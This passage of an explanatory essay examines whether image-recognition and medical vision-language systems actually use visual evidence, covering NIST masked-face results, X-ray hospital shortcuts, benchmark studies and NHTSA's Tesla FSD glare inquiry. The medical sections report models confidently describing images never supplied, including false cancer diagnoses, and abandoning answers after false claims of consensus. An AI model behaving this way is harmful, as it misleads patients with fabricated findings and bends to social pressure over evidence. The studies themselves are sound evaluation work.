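On masked faces, the median false non-match rate was about 25% lower for the newer algorithms than for the older ones. Some developers cut their rate to a tenth of its earlier level. By November 2020, the best algorithms did about as well on masked faces as the best algorithms of mid-2017 did on unmasked ones.

The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*, links the improvement to developers training their algorithms for masks. Ngan and colleagues also see evidence that some developers adapted their algorithms, but they don't know whether any particular algorithm was designed with masks in mind. NIST runs each algorithm as a closed program, so its results don't show whether an improvement came from new training photographs or a new architecture.

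Two other facts complicate the training explanation. A few pre-pandemic algorithms were still among the most accurate on masked faces in November, so some developers had built software that tolerated masks before masks were common. NIST also raised the time limit for extracting facial features from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors*. Algorithms could use the extra time for more computation, with or without feedback.

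NIST's results can be explained without feedback, and new training data is still the simpler explanation. In the LAION-C experiments, further training nearly tripled a feed-forward transformer's accuracy on sticker-covered objects without any change to its layers.

### When the mask counts as part of the face

False matches are more informative about how the algorithms treat a mask. They usually became slightly rarer when only one photograph showed a mask, but when both did, most algorithms accepted impostors 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold.

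A simple invented algorithm would behave in the same way. It gives up to 40 points for similarity around the eyes and up to 60 for the rest of the face, and accepts a pair that scores at least 70:

| Pair of photographs | Eyes | Rest of face | Total | Decision | Decision from eyes alone (at least 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, no masks | 36 | 54 | 90 | Accept | Accept |
| Same person, one mask | 36 | 10 | 46 | Reject (wrong) | Accept |
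| Two strangers, no masks | 15 | 20 | 35 | Reject | Reject |
| Two strangers, one mask | 15 | 10 | 25 | Reject | Reject |
| Two strangers, two masks | 15 | 58 | 73 | Accept (wrong) | Reject |

The algorithm treats the mask as part of the face. This makes it less likely to match a masked photo to an unmasked photo of the same person, because a mask doesn't look like a mouth, and more likely to match two different people wearing masks, because the masks look alike. Ignoring the covered region would correct both mistakes, but some errors would remain because the eyes alone carry less information than a whole face.

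Ngan and colleagues sketch a system of this kind. It detects whether each face is masked, then compares the whole faces if neither is, or only the areas around the eyes if at least one is. This is a crude form of explaining away, since the mask accounts for the missing mouth. It needs no feedback, because the mask detector runs first and passes its result forwards. Algorithms from two companies, Idemia and Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate for every combination of masked and unmasked photographs. Their methods aren't public, but such a system should produce results like these.

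Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones. NIST doesn't know why. The masks were digital, so their colour must have affected the software rather than the camera's exposure, which a real black mask can affect. An algorithm that didn't use the covered area at all would make the same errors whatever the mask's colour. The problem resembles the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found when they blacked out parts of photographs.

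Digital masks also fit each face and have a uniform colour, so real masks may cause different errors. The error rates are almost six years old. NIST continued the evaluation and renamed it in 2023. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by the vendor Neurotechnology, mentions 263 submissions and the company's high ranking, but rankings don't show how much masks still reduce accuracy.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

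In medical imaging, the better-known problem is an extra clue that has little to do with the disease, rather than hidden evidence, as with a masked face. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

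An invented example shows how well this can work. Suppose a dataset has 100 scans from a hospital where 40 patients have pneumonia and 100 from a hospital where 2 do. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every scan from the first one a higher score. If we pick one sick and one healthy patient at random, the sick patient has the higher score with probability

(40/42) × (98/158) ≈ 0.59

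The two patients come from the same hospital, and so have the same score, with probability

(40/42) × (60/158) + (2/42) × (98/158) ≈ 0.39

Counting ties as half, the classifier's area under the ROC curve is 0.59 + 0.39/2 ≈ 0.79, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Within either hospital, it gets only 0.5. Covering the lungs would change neither figure, because the classifier never used them. Adding feedback connections wouldn't help unless they changed what the classifier learned.

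### Medical questions without the image

Today's medical models often receive text as well as an image, which gives them more cues to choose from. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six vision-language models on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with one or more medical images. The researchers first compared accuracy with and without the images:

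| Accuracy (%) | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

On JAMA, most of the models lost only a few points without the images. That doesn't make their answers shortcuts, because doctors also use a patient's age, symptoms and history, and a description can be enough for a diagnosis. But a model could wrongly follow a typical description when the image shows something else.

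Clinicians helped select 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that require the image and whose text gives no clues. Guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, so it kept about 38% of its above-chance accuracy. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. A large drop in accuracy can therefore result from refusals as well as from reliance on the image.

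Gu and colleagues then looked for the source of the remaining accuracy. When they shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's text-only score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, and they conclude that models rely partly on the options' positions. But the drop amounts to ten questions, and shuffling raised GPT-5's score with images by eight questions, which they attribute mainly to chance. The other models' text-only scores also fell, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the text-only drop, but the effect is small.

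Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. When the researchers swapped all four for answers to unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell to 20%, the same as guessing. The model had apparently been using associations among the original options, such as which diagnoses tend to appear together and which of them is usually right.

With the images, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. The questions and options were identical with and without the images, so the images must account for the 71-point gap between 20% and 90.9%. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 uses medical images, though perhaps only coarsely, since recognising that a picture shows skin is enough to rule out four lung diseases.

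### Swapping one medical image for another

Swapping an image for one that supports a different answer is a better test of whether a model uses the original. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes a broader set of comparisons among the real image, a blank one, one with shuffled pixels, no image, and a misleadingly similar image chosen by a search algorithm.

Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models fail to revise their answers and rely on brittle associations between images and labels.

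The numbers support the milder conclusion that GPT-5 often followed the new image, but far from always. With the original images, it chose the original answer 83.3% of the time, so it chose the option that later became correct at most 16.7% of the time. If it had ignored the swap, its new score could not have been higher than that. It scored 51.7%, so it must have switched to the new correct answer on at least 35% of the questions. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

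*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about images in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Another changed its answers when the image changed, but not in line with the correct answers. Four systems did use the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped in an X-ray for which the opposite answer was right.

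The share of answers kept would range from none, for a model that read every X-ray correctly, to all, for a model that ignored the images. But a model that relies entirely on the image will also keep an answer whenever it misreads the new X-ray. If it reads 65% of the new X-rays correctly, it will keep 35% of its old answers. The four systems may therefore have kept some answers because they misread the new X-rays, not because they ignored them.

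A medical model that received only the question text scored 55.3%, outscoring two of the systems that also had the images. On questions that needed the image, the best system beat the text-only model by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy. This measure averages accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and accuracy on those whose answer is "no", so a model can't gain by always answering "yes". The advantage is real but small for a system meant to read X-rays.

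In a hospital, a model may also have access to a radiologist's report, which can already contain the answer. *ModaLens* (2026) tested how this affects MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model. It used 3,199 pairs of X-ray cases from 293 patients, with 14 questions about each case. Researchers kept the question and report the same and swapped the X-ray for another, usually from the same patient.

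The researchers also blocked the model's direct access to the words of the report, starting at different layers. Swapping the X-ray affected the answers more when the block began at an early layer, but not when it began at a later one. So direct access to the report in the early layers seems to make the model less responsive to the image. This interaction happens in a forward pass and needs no feedback.

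Two X-rays of the same patient may show the same condition, in which case the answer shouldn't change. The correct labels also came from the reports, so the test measures how much the model responds to the image, not whether it reads the image correctly.

### Confident answers about missing images

In everyday use, an image can go missing, for example when an upload fails. Across 20 categories, Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing image in more than 60% of cases. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

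They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. It often answered that the image was normal or gave no diagnosis, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total. These included skin cancer and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could be told they have melanoma.

A model can score well on a medical benchmark without using the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the benchmark that would be useless for reading a patient's X-ray.

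Users might hope to recognise an unfounded diagnosis by challenging it. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), researchers tested this on 60 questions from the Italian State Examination, with either the real medical image or a blank one:

| Answers that the model abandoned (%) | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| After an expression of doubt without any reasons | 62.5 | 51.8 |
| After a false claim that others agreed on a different answer | 94.4 | 98.1 |

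When challenged, the model stuck to its answers about a blank image roughly as firmly as its answers about a real one. When the challenge was a simple expression of doubt, it stuck to the blank-image answers slightly more firmly, although the uncertainty range for that difference almost includes zero. Of 100 changed answers, 99 changed for the worse.

The model initially pointed out the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions and declined to answer between four and six, but it gave up those refusals under pressure. The test covered only one model and a small set of questions, but the result suggests that a user can't tell from a model's firmness whether it has seen the evidence.

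### Driving in glare, fog and dust

A car's driving system needs to detect poor visibility in time to warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it.

By March 2026, the regulator had identified nine such crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that FSD relies on cameras alone, and that Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021. Tesla then introduced software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver. The alleged defect is that this software fails to do so.

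In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before the collision. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

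NHTSA describes its findings so far as raising concerns. It hasn't established that FSD has a safety defect, or that FSD crashes more often in poor visibility than human drivers do. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing the distance driven in such conditions. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

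On the day it closed the first stage, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis that covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more incidents. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with replies due by 12 August. The letter still calls the defect "alleged". A search in October 2026 found no recall, closure of the case or published reply.

The regulator's requests indicate which explanations it is considering. It wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the warning software, which would show whether the software had little training on these conditions. It asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It also asks why Tesla changed the visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, since a driver can miss a warning even if the software gives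 one.

If the sun swamps a camera's sensor, the image may contain no trace of the vehicle ahead. Neither deeper processing nor feedback can recover the vehicle from that image alone. The car would need another sensor, such as radar, or a memory of what it saw before the glare. This problem rarely arises in laboratory comparisons of networks.

### Feedback within an image, across frames and through a second look

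"Feedback" usually means connections that carry signals from later layers back to earlier ones while the network processes a single image. None of the figures above comes from testing a system with and without these connections. NIST's algorithms are closed programs, the medical tests mostly changed the images and the questions, and NHTSA's documents don't describe FSD's network. The measured gains from feedback all come from laboratory networks. For example, Choksi and colleagues' feedback loop improved results by a few percentage points on most of their noisy photographs.

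Memory across frames could help a car keep track of road users who are temporarily hidden. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a parked van at 1.5 metres per second and stays hidden for two seconds. A system that processes each frame separately loses track of her, while one that stores her position and speed can predict that she will be 3 metres further on. If its speed estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres per second, it will misplace her by 1 metre, and the error will grow for as long as she stays hidden. Memory doesn't help if she was already behind the van when the car arrived, because the system has no earlier sighting of her to use.

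NHTSA refers to vehicles that FSD "lost track of or never detected" but doesn't say how many fall into each group. Better memory might have helped with a vehicle the system had already seen, but it couldn't have helped with one the cameras had never picked up. NHTSA also doesn't ask specifically, in any of its 24 requests, what FSD remembers from earlier frames.

Tesla's documents don't show how much memory improves FSD. The closest measurement comes from Higashi and colleagues' noise-removal network, in which memory reduced error by 13%, but that network didn't have to find hidden objects. A test for driving would use recordings in which a road user disappears behind something, and compare the same system with its memory intact and with its memory reset after every frame. It should also include a feed-forward network that receives all the recent frames together. Researchers would also need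 to count false alarms, because the system's memory of a pedestrian who has turned back could make the car brake unnecessarily.

The remaining possibility is a model that processes an image, selects part of it, enlarges that part and processes it again. The vision encoder can be entirely feed-forward on each pass, but the system as a whole has a loop because the model's first interpretation determines what the encoder receives next. Unlike feedback between layers, a second pass can also add information. Models often receive large images at reduced resolution, and an enlarged crop restores the lost detail.

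The medical results don't measure the effect of cropping or zooming either, because none of the comparisons switched them off. They do suggest two precautions for measuring it. Asadi and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason raised their accuracy both with and without the images, so an improvement from longer processing needn't come from seeing more. Gu and colleagues describe cases in which a model reasoned step by step from image features it had misread or invented. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of looks and the same time in both conditions, but let it choose the crops in one condition and use random crops in the other.
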